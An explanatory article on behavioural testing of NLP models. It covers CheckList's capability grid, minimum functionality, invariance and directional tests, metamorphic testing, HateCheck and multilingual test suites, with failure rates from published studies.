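# Behavioural testing of language models: capability grids, generated test cases and fixing what fails

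## What behavioural testing is and why accuracy is not enough

Behavioural testing checks a language model's responses without examining its internal workings. A tester decides how the model should respond to certain inputs, runs it on them, and counts how often it responds differently. The method comes from software engineering, as does its purpose, which is to help the people who maintain a system learn from a failed test what to repair.

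In November 2019, such a test exposed a failure in the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, which classified text as positive, negative or neutral. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that each service marked as negative at least nine in ten sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't," which nobody would read as a complaint. Microsoft's team was already testing its model on public benchmarks and on smaller datasets of its own, including one for negation.

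### Three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues tried out their method, CheckList, on three tasks, one of which was sentiment analysis. The usual research dataset for sentiment analysis, SST-2, consists of sentences from film reviews that people have marked as positive or negative. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, has 67,000 of these sentences for training and 1,800 for testing. A model that has learned the task should label "This was a good flight" positive.

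In duplicate-question detection, the model predicts whether two questions have the same meaning. The Quora Question Pairs dataset comes from the question-and-answer website Quora. "Is John a teacher?" and "Is John an accredited teacher?" are not duplicates, although they differ by one word. Around 63% of the pairs are non-duplicates, so a program that always answered "no" would be right about 63% of the time, more often than a coin toss.

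In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage and a question, and has to pick out the stretch of the passage that answers the question. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers to write 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", so the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is "gravity".

Most of the models that researchers tested on these tasks were fine-tuned. Developers took a model that had already learned general patterns of language from a large body of text, such as BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), and trained it further on a much smaller set of labelled examples of one task. This adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it performed that task. BERT and RoBERTa are tiny compared with the general-purpose chat models of 2026, and results about them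 are now of historical interest, but the reasoning behind the tests does not depend on model size.

### What held-out accuracy leaves out

The standard way to judge such a model is held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples the model has never trained on. Developers train on the larger part of a dataset, usually keep a portion called the validation data for choosing settings, and test on the rest. Rajpurkar and colleagues divided SQuAD by article, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing. A model that had only memorised its training questions would therefore do badly on the test.

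Models from 2019 scored above humans on some benchmarks but could still fail a simple question. A version of BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD reached an F1 score of 93.2, compared with the 86.8 that Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for humans. F1 measures the overlap between an answer and the reference answer. BERT and RoBERTa had also passed human accuracy on the Quora pairs. When Ribeiro and colleagues gave the SQuAD model a passage stating that Aaron is an editor and Mark is an actor, and asked who is not an actor, it answered "Mark".

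Accuracy can mislead partly because held-out data share the biases of the training data. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) describes a familiar example, in which a classifier must sort messages from internet discussion groups by topic. Writers in some groups had distinctive punctuation habits, and classifiers learned to use the punctuation marks as clues. This is a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answer on the data at hand without the ability the data were meant to teach. Held-out messages by the same writers contain the same marks, so the shortcut works on them too and fails only on text from elsewhere.

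The other weakness of accuracy is that it is a single average. Suppose one in two hundred held-out sentences has its negation at the end, like the sentence about the plane. A model that gets all of these wrong loses only half a percentage point, and the developer can't tell from the score which kind of sentence it got wrong.

Computing accuracy separately for each slice of the data, meaning each subset of inputs that share some describable property, can still miss large differences between models. Ribeiro and colleagues did this for negation, which occurs in 18% of the SST-2 validation sentences. BERT scored 91.5% on that slice and RoBERTa 93.9%, both about a point below their overall results. These figures suggest that the two models handle negation well and about equally, but on sentences like the one about the plane, BERT failed 84.8% of the time and RoBERTa 7.2%. The slice probably hid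 this difference because a film review can contain a "not" and still make its verdict clear in other words. Sorting the old data more finely does not remove the bias in how people collected them, so somebody has to write new inputs.

### Ideas borrowed from software testing

Software engineers call a test "black-box" when it uses only a program's inputs and outputs. With such tests, a tester can examine a commercial language model without access to its weights or training data, and can run the same tests on a competitor's. The tests can also reveal when information in a model has little effect on its output, which inspecting the model's internals may miss. Researchers sometimes train a small classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal representations to find out what information they contain. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which a probe recognised names from BERT's representations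 with 96.7% accuracy. Yet BERT fine-tuned for sentiment or for the Quora pairs changed some of its answers when the testers swapped one name for another.

The unit test, a small check on one component of a program, comes from the same tradition. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Learning Testing* that a learned system has no obvious parts to test separately, because its behaviour emerges from the data, learning program and framework together. CheckList therefore adapts the idea by testing abilities instead of components. Its simplest tests are sets of short sentences with known answers. Each set checks a single behaviour, such as recognising that "The food is not poor" is not a criticism.

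A test oracle is a procedure for deciding whether a program's output is correct. Many programs have no oracle, or only one that takes a lot of work to use. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) shows how to test without one, using the example of a program that computes sines. Few people can say whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12). But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compare the results without knowing either value. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. A search engine allows a similar but looser check, since adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results.

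T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed the technique in a 1998 technical report that later appeared online as *Metamorphic Testing* (2020). Their starting point was the test that a program has apparently passed, which they used as raw material for further tests aimed at errors the first one might have missed. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give the general form for a system *f* and two or more inputs:

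*Rᵢ*(*x₁*, …, *xₙ*) ⇒ *Rₒ*(*f*(*x₁*), …, *f*(*xₙ*)), with *n* ≥ 2

The test fails when the relation *Rᵢ* holds between the inputs but the relation *Rₒ* does not hold between the outputs. For example, *Rᵢ* may be "*x₂* is a paraphrase of *x₁*" and *Rₒ* "the two answers are the same". GPT-4 failed this test when judging whether one sentence follows from another. It answered "neutral" for one version and "entailment" for its paraphrase.

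Cho and colleagues ran some 560,000 metamorphic tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, models from 2023 and 2024, and compared the outcomes with human labels. In about 11% of the test groups, the model violated the relation although its answer to the original input was right, so the labelled data alone would have missed the fault. In about 27%, the original answer was wrong but the relation still held, so the metamorphic test passed despite a consistent mistake.

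The three researchers examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. False alarms arose most often because the change to the input had gone too far or not far enough. For example, a rule for adding spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and a different answer to that question is hardly a fault. The sine program avoids this problem because π − 12 is an exact change to the input, whereas a rule for changing text may not keep the meaning exactly the same.

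In *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, Karanam and Bhargav (2026) tested a small classifier, fine-tuned on SST-2, on about 200 short reviews. The classifier kept its answer after 100% of synonym replacements, 98.5% of typing errors and 96.5% of changes in word order. When they inserted a negation that should have reversed the sentiment, it changed its answer correctly in only 28.5% of cases. The high scores mean little by themselves, because a program that called every review positive would score 100% on all three tests. The negation result is more informative, though the negations came from templates and some may not have reversed the meaning of the whole review.

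### What a bug is when there is no line to correct

In ordinary software, a bug is a fault in the code that keeps the program from behaving as required, and a programmer removes it by editing the code. When a sentiment model misreads the sentence about the plane, it is following a rule that nobody wrote, which training produced and spread over a great many weights.

Researchers have therefore used the word "bug" in several ways. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found that some use it for errors in the training code, and others for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), define a bug by its cause, as contamination in learning or prediction that makes the model give wrong answers or learn associations that cause errors. That definition suits people who can inspect the training data. A black-box tester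 cannot see causes, and so needs to define a bug by behaviour, as a systematic wrong behaviour on a set of inputs that someone can describe.

Both parts of that definition matter. In *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) argue that correctness is not an absolute requirement for a learned model, and that its users can tolerate errors while their proportion stays within set limits. A tester can therefore conclude little from one wrong answer. They add that many similar failures lie close to any failing input, so the hundredth example of the same fault adds much less information than the first. The description (for example, "a bad expectation, then its denial") lets a tester write new inputs of the same kind to measure how often the model fails on them and, later, to check whether a repair worked.

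A fix changes the training data, the model's weights or its instructions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe a 2016 experiment with the discussion-group messages in which crowdworkers looked at the words a classifier had relied on and picked out those it should have ignored. The researchers deleted these words from the training data and retrained the model. They did this for three rounds, and the classifier generalised better after each. Fine-tuning on the failed tests changes the weights more directly. A developer using a general-purpose model can also rewrite its instructions without changing the weights.

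Correcting one line of a program leaves the other lines as they were, but retraining a model to fix one behaviour can change others, because the same weights serve many behaviours. This makes a third borrowed idea important, the cycle of test, fix and retest, which Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022) applied to language models in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*. They found that a sentiment model labelled neutral remarks such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative, and fine-tuned it on the failures. The new model passed those tests, but retesting showed that it now labelled almost anything about immigration as neutral, including "I oppose the Muslim ban". Another round of fine-tuning corrected both errors. Retesting requires new test cases because, as Microsoft's *Partnering people with large language models to find and fix bugs* explains, tests used to fix a model have become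 training data.

Many studies test models without using the results to improve them. Ghamizi and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on testing deep-learning systems from leading software-engineering venues, and 21 did not use their tests to improve the model in any respect. CheckList also finds faults without repairing them.

### Challenge sets before CheckList

Hand-written tests for language systems date back to at least 1996, when FraCaS, a suite of inference problems, tested linguistic theories on a small, uniform set of examples. Wang and colleagues drew on it for a diagnostic set within GLUE. They took sentences from news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers and edited each one slightly to bring out a phenomenon such as double negation, which produced 1,100 labelled examples. To check for shortcuts, they trained two classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair. These scored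 32.7% and 36.4% on the diagnostic set, about the same as guessing among three labels.

Other researchers tested for particular weaknesses. Jia and Liang showed in 2017 that adding an irrelevant sentence to the end of a passage could mislead reading-comprehension models, and Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 that spelling noise could make machine translation fail.

Most of these challenge sets dealt with inference between sentences, and many were small or looked unlike text that people write. CheckList contributed a procedure that testers could apply to almost any task, using a grid that pairs abilities with kinds of test and software that turns one sentence pattern into hundreds of cases. Many challenge sets had collected extreme examples, but CheckList's basic tests use easier sentences that any competent system should get right, so a failure is hard to excuse. Its metamorphic tests run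 on unlabelled text, such as real tweets to airlines, which partly addresses the problem of artificial examples.

Ribeiro and colleagues meant their tests to complement benchmarks, not replace them. The tests are not designed to find mislabelled training data or worst-case security holes, and passing them proves little. For example, when the commercial services correctly rated "I am a black woman" as neutral, the researchers concluded only that the services were not unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

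## Choosing capabilities and test types

Before writing tests, a team has to decide what to test. CheckList offers a grid for this, with a row for each capability (a broad ability the task needs, such as handling negation) and a column for each test type (the kind of expectation a test checks). A cell can hold several tests. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the grid with three rows for Google's sentiment service. The numbers are failure rates, meaning the share of a test's cases where the model did not behave as expected.

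| Capability | Minimum functionality test | Invariance test | Directional expectation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | not applicable |
| Negation | 76.4% | not applicable | not applicable |

The grid helps testers think of tests by having them go from cell to cell and consider what could go wrong in each. The middle row shows why it helps to have more than one column. Google's service passed every case of a simple test with names in it, but changed its answer on a fifth of real tweets when the testers swapped one place name for another.

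### The ten suggested capabilities

Ribeiro and colleagues recommend that testers consider at least ten capabilities. The examples come from their tests for sentiment analysis, duplicate-question detection and reading comprehension.

| Capability | What the model has to handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and parts of speech | Words that matter for the task | "That cabin crew is extraordinary" is positive |
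| Taxonomy | Synonyms, antonyms, categories | "How can I become more vocal?" and "How can I become more outspoken?" are duplicates |
| Robustness | Typing errors and irrelevant changes | Changing "thanks" to "thakns" leaves the sentiment as it was |
| Named entities | Names of people and places | Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline leaves the sentiment as it was |
| Fairness | Equal treatment of social groups | Changing "Christian" to "Buddhist" in "Hannah is a Christian model" leaves the sentiment as it was |
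| Temporal | The order of events | "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" is positive |
| Negation | "Not" and similar words | "It isn't a lousy customer service" is not negative |
| Coreference | What a pronoun refers to | After "Melissa and Antonio are friends. He is a journalist", the journalist is Antonio |
| Semantic roles | Who does what to whom | After "Richard bothers Elizabeth", the answer to "Who is bothered?" is Elizabeth |
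| Logic | Consistency between answers | If question A duplicates question B, then B duplicates A |

The list mixes topics in linguistics (coreference and semantic roles) with an engineering concern (robustness) and a social one (fairness). The capabilities also overlap, so a test for one can expose a fault in another. In one negation test, a BERT model read passages like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and had to say who was a doctor. It wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the names were swapped, it wrongly picked the woman only 3.2% of the time, so most of its errors came from gender bias rather than from difficulty with negation.

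### The three test types

A minimum functionality test (MFT) is a set of simple inputs with known correct answers. An invariance test (INV) changes an input in a way that should not affect the model's answer, such as adding a typing error. In a directional expectation test (DIR), the change should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make its sentiment more positive. INVs and DIRs are metamorphic tests, which compare the outputs for related inputs, as in testing whether sin(12) equals sin(π − 12).

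Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, put all three into one notation. A test case is a pair (*X*, *b*), where *X* is a list of inputs and *b* is the expectation function. For each input, the model returns a probability for every possible label. The function *b* takes these predictions for the whole list and returns 1 if the model behaved as expected and 0 if it did not. Let *ŷ₀* be the prediction for the original input, *ŷ₁*, …, *ŷₙ* the predictions for its changed versions, and argmax *ŷ* the label with the highest probability. Then *b* = 1 under these conditions:

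- MFT: argmax *ŷ₀* = *y*, where *y* is the correct label and *X* holds a single input
- INV: argmax *ŷᵢ* = argmax *ŷ₀* for every *i* from 1 to *n*
- DIR: *δ*(*ŷ₀*, *ŷᵢ*) = 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*

The tester chooses the comparison *δ* to suit the expectation. If the model should not become more confident, *δ* is 1 when *ŷᵢ*[*c\**] ≤ *ŷ₀*[*c\**], where *c\** is the label the model predicted for the original input. A test's pass rate is the average of *b* over all its cases, and its failure rate is one minus the pass rate.

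CheckList's own tests are more lenient than these formulas. Suppose a model gives a tweet a 0.80 probability of being positive, and 0.85 after the tester adds "You are lame." Under the strict rule that positive sentiment must not rise, the model fails and *b* is 0. CheckList counted a failure only when the score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1, so this model would pass. Google's 34.6% failure rate in the grid therefore includes only changes larger than 0.1. For INVs, a model failed only if its label changed and its probability shifted by more than 0.1.

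In some DIRs, the correct label for the changed input is known. "How many people are there in England?" and "What is the population of England?" are duplicates, but if the tester changes "England" to "Turkey" in one of them, they are not. In such a test, *b* uses only the prediction for the new pair and compares it with the label "not duplicate", as in an MFT.

### One row, from left to right

For example, in the negation row for a sentiment model, the MFT cell is easy to fill because negation affects sentiment in several ways and a short sentence can illustrate each. Google's 76.4% comes from plain negated praise, such as "I didn't love the food." A negated criticism ("The food is not poor") should not be negative, and Google's service failed 54.2% of these cases. A negated neutral statement ("This aircraft is not private") should stay neutral, and the service failed 39.6%. It did worse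 when the negation was far from the word it applied to. It failed 90.4% of sentences with the negation at the end, like the one about the plane that wasn't awful, and all sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

An invariance test (INV) for negation would need an edit that involves negation but preserves the sentiment. Adding or deleting "not" usually changes the sentiment. Changing "is not" to "isn't" preserves it, but a model could misread both forms in the same way and still pass, so passing would be weak evidence that the model handles negation.

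For a DIR, the tester could insert a negation into a real tweet and expect the sentiment to change, but the direction of the change depends on the original tweet's sentiment, which nobody has labelled. A program would also have to find the right place for the "not", and a tweet like "Great trip on 2672 yesterday" has no verb to negate. Ribeiro and colleagues marked both cells "N/A" and explained only that testers should use all three types "when possible". A team could fill both cells with enough effort, but the MFTs test the ability more directly.

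The task determines which cells stay empty. For sentiment analysis, the named-entity row has no DIR test, because changing a name should not change the sentiment. Duplicate-question detection does have a DIR test in that row, because two duplicate questions about Donald Trump stop being duplicates if the tester changes the name in one of them to John Green. An empty cell is not evidence that a model handles the capability well.

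### Choosing between the types

MFTs need labels. Testers can label them with little effort by writing sentences whose answer is obvious, and with a template, a sentence pattern with slots to fill, they can label hundreds at a time. Luz de Araujo and Roth count about 68,000 MFT cases in CheckList's sentiment suite, compared with 9,000 for DIR and 8,000 for INV. But sentences written this way are short and artificial, whereas INVs and DIRs can use real, unlabelled text.

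A model that gives the same prediction for every input passes every INV, which is why Karanam and Bhargav's high scores were hard to interpret. It also passes any DIR whose *δ* uses ≤ or ≥, because equality satisfies both. Luz de Araujo and Roth found that this can happen in practice. After they trained a BERT sentiment model further on INV and DIR cases alone, it classified 95% of film reviews as negative, when only 47% were. Good INV and DIR results are therefore informative only alongside MFT results or ordinary accuracy.

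Another problem with DIRs is that many classifiers have very high confidence in almost all their predictions. The BERT sentiment model in the same study had an average confidence of 0.97 on the test suite. Some of the suite's DIRs add a softening phrase such as "a little" or "somewhat" and require that the model's confidence not rise, but a confidence of 0.97 can rise by only 0.03. With a margin of 0.1, like the one in CheckList's tests with added phrases, no case with an original confidence above 0.9 could fail. A low failure rate on such a test may mean only that the model's confidence was already close to the maximum.

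Even if confidence had room to move, the test would rest on the doubtful assumption that confidence measures how strong a sentiment is. A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to a label, and it tends to fall when a sentence is difficult or ambiguous. "The flight was somewhat pleasant" is mild but clear praise, and a good classifier could label it positive with as much confidence as "The flight was wonderful." Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest reserving tests of intensity for tasks whose labels have degrees, such as star ratings. A tester who sees only a chat model's words also has no probabilities to compare.

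Instead of these three columns, *Robustness Gym* (2021), a software toolkit, divides tests into four categories: subpopulations (slices of existing data), transformations of inputs, ready-made evaluation sets and adversarial attacks.

### Capabilities, functionalities and test cases

The heading "negation" is too broad to show what a model got wrong. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite of tests for models that detect hate speech, therefore uses three levels. The top level is the functionality class, which corresponds to a capability in CheckList. Each class contains functionalities, which are specific behaviours, and each functionality has its own test cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth apply the same levels to sentiment analysis, where the negation class can include the functionality "a negated positive statement is negative". One of its test cases is "The movie was not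 good", with the expected answer "negative".

HateCheck's negation class shows why the middle level is necessary. One of its two functionalities covers sentences that negation makes hateful, such as a claim that a group's lives "do not matter". The other covers sentences that negation makes harmless, such as a statement that no member of the group deserves to die. A BERT model fine-tuned on tweets classified 85.0% of the first kind correctly and 12.8% of the second. SiftNinja, a commercial moderation service, scored 2.9% and 96.2%. Both got about half of the class right, but BERT flagged most of the sentences as hateful and SiftNinja flagged almost none.

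Test cases in different rows can share properties, such as the group that a sentence targets. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, call these properties aspects. HateCheck's templates produce the same sentences about seven groups, so a tester can compare a model's results across groups. The BERT model classified 34.9% of the cases about women correctly, compared with between 69% and 74% for each of the other six groups. The results by functionality do not show this difference.

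### Rows from interviews and known errors

Ribeiro and colleagues describe their list as a starting point and expect testers to add rows for their own task. Röttger and colleagues built nearly a whole grid of such rows. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate, mostly by monitoring and reporting it. Few interviewees had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. The researchers asked practical questions such as "What sort of content have you seen moderation systems get wrong?"

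The researchers turned themes from the interviews into functionalities. The most frequent complaint was that systems flag counter speech, in which someone quotes a hateful remark to condemn it. Another functionality came from an interviewee who explained that people put "I think that" before a hateful statement because the law gives more latitude to opinions. Others came from published classifications of abuse and analyses of errors in earlier models, which had trouble with negation and harmless uses of words like "gay".

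This produced 59 candidates, of which Röttger and colleagues kept 29, grouped into 11 classes. They dropped candidates that went beyond a single piece of English text, such as those involving images or the context of a conversation. They also dropped candidates where the interviewees and the literature did not agree on what was hateful. This ruled out humour; as one interviewee put it, "it's a value judgment thing." Requiring agreement gives every test a clear answer, but it also means that HateCheck leaves out some of the cases that moderators find hardest.

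Eighteen of the 29 functionalities cover hateful content and eleven cover non-hateful content. The non-hateful sentences differ as little as possible from hateful ones, so "I love immigrants" is paired with "I hate immigrants". A model that reacts to keywords will get one of the two wrong. In CheckList's terms, all 29 functionalities are MFTs, so the grid has a single column.

The complaint about counter speech was justified. When the researchers tested Perspective, a moderation service from Google's Jigsaw unit, in December 2020, it correctly passed only 15.6% of the replies that quoted hate and 18.4% of those that referred to it. Other suggestions exposed few errors. One interviewee had said that people phrase threats as general statements ("We should get rid of" a group) to stay within the law, but Perspective caught all of these and the two BERT models caught 91.4% and 83.6%. The interviews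 did bring in people who knew which errors cause harm, but the study can't show that interviews find better rows than linguists do, since earlier research had already named counter speech as a source of error.

### Rows from a company's own rules

A company with written rules can turn them into rows of a capability grid. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) did this for an offensive-content detector at Microsoft. They first wrote down what the detector should catch, and the definitions became its capabilities: derogatory descriptions of people, negation, violence, unsafe content such as instructions for making drugs, sexually suggestive content, and robustness to typing errors.

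The detector had an F1 score of about 80 on its usual test set of 10,000 examples. F1 combines the share of its flags that were correct with the share of offensive content it caught. On the new tests, the detector missed 47.4% of derogatory statements about individuals, 22.8% of those about groups, and 59.1% of offensive sentences with two typing errors. It missed only 6% of the unsafe content, possibly because such requests tend to contain words that signal unsafe content.

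Bhatt and colleagues used only offensive test sentences in this grid because offensive examples were the minority in most datasets, including their own, because harmless content has no pattern from which to make templates, and because missing offensive content was worse than raising a false alarm. But a detector that flagged every sentence would pass all of these tests, whereas it would fail HateCheck's harmless contrasts.

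The study also shows that results depend heavily on who writes the tests. Five people wrote tests independently from the same guidelines, and the same detector failed between 20% and 38% of each person's cases. The spread was wider for negation, with failure rates of 2.6% on one person's tests, 18.3% on another's, and 32% to 46% across four kinds of negation in a third set. Two teams could therefore use the same grid on the same model and disagree about whether it handles negation. One of the five people wrote no tests for unsafe content.

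Each person took between half a working day and two days to fill in the rows. They found it hard to invent tests from scratch, and harder to know which tests were good without seeing how the model answered.

### Rows for other languages

The quickest way to test a model in another language is to translate an English grid. In *Multilingual CheckList* (K, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), six Hindi-speaking developers tried three ways to create Hindi tests. Writing them from scratch took the longest, translating the English ones was faster, and correcting templates that a program had extracted from machine translations was fastest. All three methods kept the capabilities in the English grid, so they were unlikely to reveal one that only Hindi requires.

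For *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), native speakers adapted the hate-speech grid to ten languages, which changed its rows. The researchers removed the rows for reclaimed slurs and for harmless words that look like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. They added rows for ways of disguising hate that English lacks, such as writing Arabic in the Latin letters and numerals of online chat, or Mandarin in Pinyin. The targeted groups also changed. For example, only the Hindi tests include lower-caste people.

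*Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) bases the rows of its grid on ways that languages differ. Five rows, including negation and numerals, apply to all 12 of its languages. Four more each apply to only one language. One covers Swahili clock time, which counts from sunrise and sunset, so 11.30 in the morning is 5.30. Another covers Mandarin measure words, which a speaker must choose according to the kind of object.

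PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, answered 98.1% of the shared tests correctly in English and 83.9% in Swahili. It scored 69.0% on Swahili clock time and 77.5% on Mandarin measure words. The largest version of its predecessor, PaLM, scored 13.6% on clock time, and smaller models scored zero. A grid translated from English would have missed these errors because it would have had no row for either feature. PaLM 2 is now old, and its scores are no guide to the models of 2026. Researchers are still building test suites for particular languages. *SEAHateCheck* (2026) provides functional tests for hate speech in Southeast Asian languages that have little training data.

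### Whether the grid helps testers

Ribeiro and colleagues tried the grid with two groups. The first was the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service, which had a long history of fixing faults that customers reported. In a session of about five hours, the team devised roughly 30 tests covering all the capabilities and had time to implement about 20. Half of the 30 were MFTs, and the rest were divided about equally between INVs and DIRs.

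The team found many faults it had not known about, and it tested negation, for which it already had a benchmark, much more thoroughly than before. It also thought of cases the researchers had missed, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied negation ("I wish it was good"). It proposed new rows, including one for sentiment that depends on an unstated expectation. For example, "There was no AC" is a complaint only if the customer expected air conditioning. The team said it would make CheckList part of its development process.

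This is encouraging, but it is closer to a testimonial than an experiment. The researchers, whose lead author worked at Microsoft, explained the method and helped write the code. They did not publish how many new faults were found, and no second team spent five hours looking for faults without the grid for comparison.

The other study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least a graduate course's worth of experience in language processing spent two hours testing a BERT model fine-tuned on the Quora question pairs. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six also received CheckList's templates and its tool for suggesting words to fill them. Afterwards the participants rated the severity of each failure from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). The averages per person were:

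| | Unaided | Capabilities only | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs of severity 3 or more | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list of capabilities, which raised the average from 2.2 to 5.5. Templates added only 0.7, less than the variation between participants. People with the list wrote more tests, and a larger share of those tests exposed a bug of severity 3 or more (about 54%, compared with 38% for the unaided group). Unaided participants tested only vocabulary, taxonomy, robustness and, in a few cases, semantic roles. None of them tested negation or the order of events, where this model was very weak.

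The exact figures are not very reliable, since each condition had only six people and a two-hour limit, but the gap between 2.2 and 5.5 is large. The unaided group might have caught up given a week. Participants rated the severity of the bugs they had found themselves, but a new rater who had written no tests arrived at nearly the same totals. More importantly, everyone wrote only MFTs, to save time. The experiment therefore supports dividing tests by capability, but it doesn't show whether the other two test types help people find more bugs.

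## Writing test cases and reading failure rates

Once a team has chosen a cell of the grid, it has to write test sentences for it. People who write them one at a time don't write many. In the experiment with the Quora model, Ribeiro and colleagues noticed that testers without templates often missed faults even when they tested the right concept, such as negation, because their cases varied too little. CheckList's templates are meant to supply that variety.

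### From a sentence to a template

A tester might start with a clearly negative sentence, such as "I didn't love the food," and look for words that could be replaced while keeping the sentence negative. "Didn't" could be another negation, "love" another positive verb, and "food" almost anything a passenger might have an opinion on. Replacing each word with a named slot gives the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}."

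Each slot needs a word list. The lists might be "didn't" and "can't say I" for the negation, "love" and "like" for the verb, and "food", "flight" and "service" for the thing. The program writes one sentence for every combination (the Cartesian product), which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, and a third verb would add six more.

The tester attaches the expected label, "negative", to the whole set at once, so the label has to be right for every combination. Where no single label is clearly right, the tester can accept more than one. "The food is not poor" could be mildly positive or neutral, so CheckList accepts either label and counts only "negative" as a failure.

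The software's word lists include first names, surnames, cities, countries, nationalities and religions. In *CheckList*, the guide to the software, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues show how to draw names and cities from the same country, as in "Ernest Picard is from Chambéry". The names come from Wikidata, so they lean towards names that appear on Wikipedia. The software also chooses between "a" and "an". Otherwise, some cases would contain a grammatical mistake and would partly test robustness to errors as well as the intended ability.

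### Words suggested by a model

The variety of test cases from a template is limited by the words its author can think of, so CheckList uses RoBERTa to suggest more. RoBERTa was trained to predict words hidden from a sentence, so it can also suggest words for a blank in a template. For "I really {mask} the flight", it suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse the lists in other tests.

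The sorting matters because RoBERTa suggests words that fit the sentence, whether or not they keep its meaning. In the software guide, its first five replacements for "good" in "This is a good movie" are "great", "horror", "bad", "terrible" and "cult". "Bad" and "terrible" reverse the label. Some templates need no sorting because any suggestion keeps the label, as when RoBERTa fills in the noun after "This is a good". To test synonyms, the tester can combine RoBERTa's suggestions with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and keep only synonyms that suit the context.

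The software also suggests words in other languages, using other models, though its developers say they can't vouch for the quality of those suggestions. In any language, the suggestions are words to which a model assigns a high probability, so the tester still has to supply rare words and slang.

### Changing existing text

Invariance and directional tests start from existing text. A perturbation function is a small program that takes a text and returns one or more changed versions. One of CheckList's functions swaps two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error. Others replace the names of people or places, expand or create contractions like "isn't", or insert "not" into a simple sentence. Testers can also write their own functions.

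The software guide gives the example of a function that replaces "John" with "Luke" and "Mark". Given "John is a man", it returns two new sentences. Given "Mary is a woman", it returns nothing, and the test leaves that sentence out of the failure rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets contain a name and the model changes its answer on 20 of them after the swap. The failure rate is 20%, but it would be 2% if the 900 tweets without a name were counted as passes.

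For directional tests, a function can add phrases. The guide's example appends each of three remarks, including "The director should be fired", to every film review in a list.

Perturbation functions are harder to write than templates, but researchers still use them to evaluate language models. The documentation for HELM, an evaluation framework from Stanford University's CRFM research centre, describes functions that swap names and others that insert synonyms or typing errors into Chinese text.

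### What the tests found in 2019 and 2020

The table gives failure rates in per cent for six of Ribeiro and colleagues' sentiment tests, which they ran on the three commercial services and on BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on SST-2. The services' results are from November 2019, and a repeat in April 2020 gave similar results.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
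| Negation at the end: "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with neutral words between: "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great" | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |
| A question answered "no": "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." | 96.8 | 90.8 | 81.6 | 55.4 | 54.8 |
| A change of opinion: "I used to hate this airline, although now I like it" | 41.0 | 36.6 | 42.2 | 18.8 | 11.0 |
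| A neutral statement: "The company is Australian" | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| A random link or user name added to a tweet | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |

These results are too old to show how 2026 products perform, but they are still useful for learning how to read a failure rate.

RoBERTa's failure rate of only 7.2% on late negation shows that bad labels don't explain why three commercial products failed nearly every case. A model could hardly pass 93% of the cases by accident if the labels were wrong. The result also shows that the technology of the time could handle the task.

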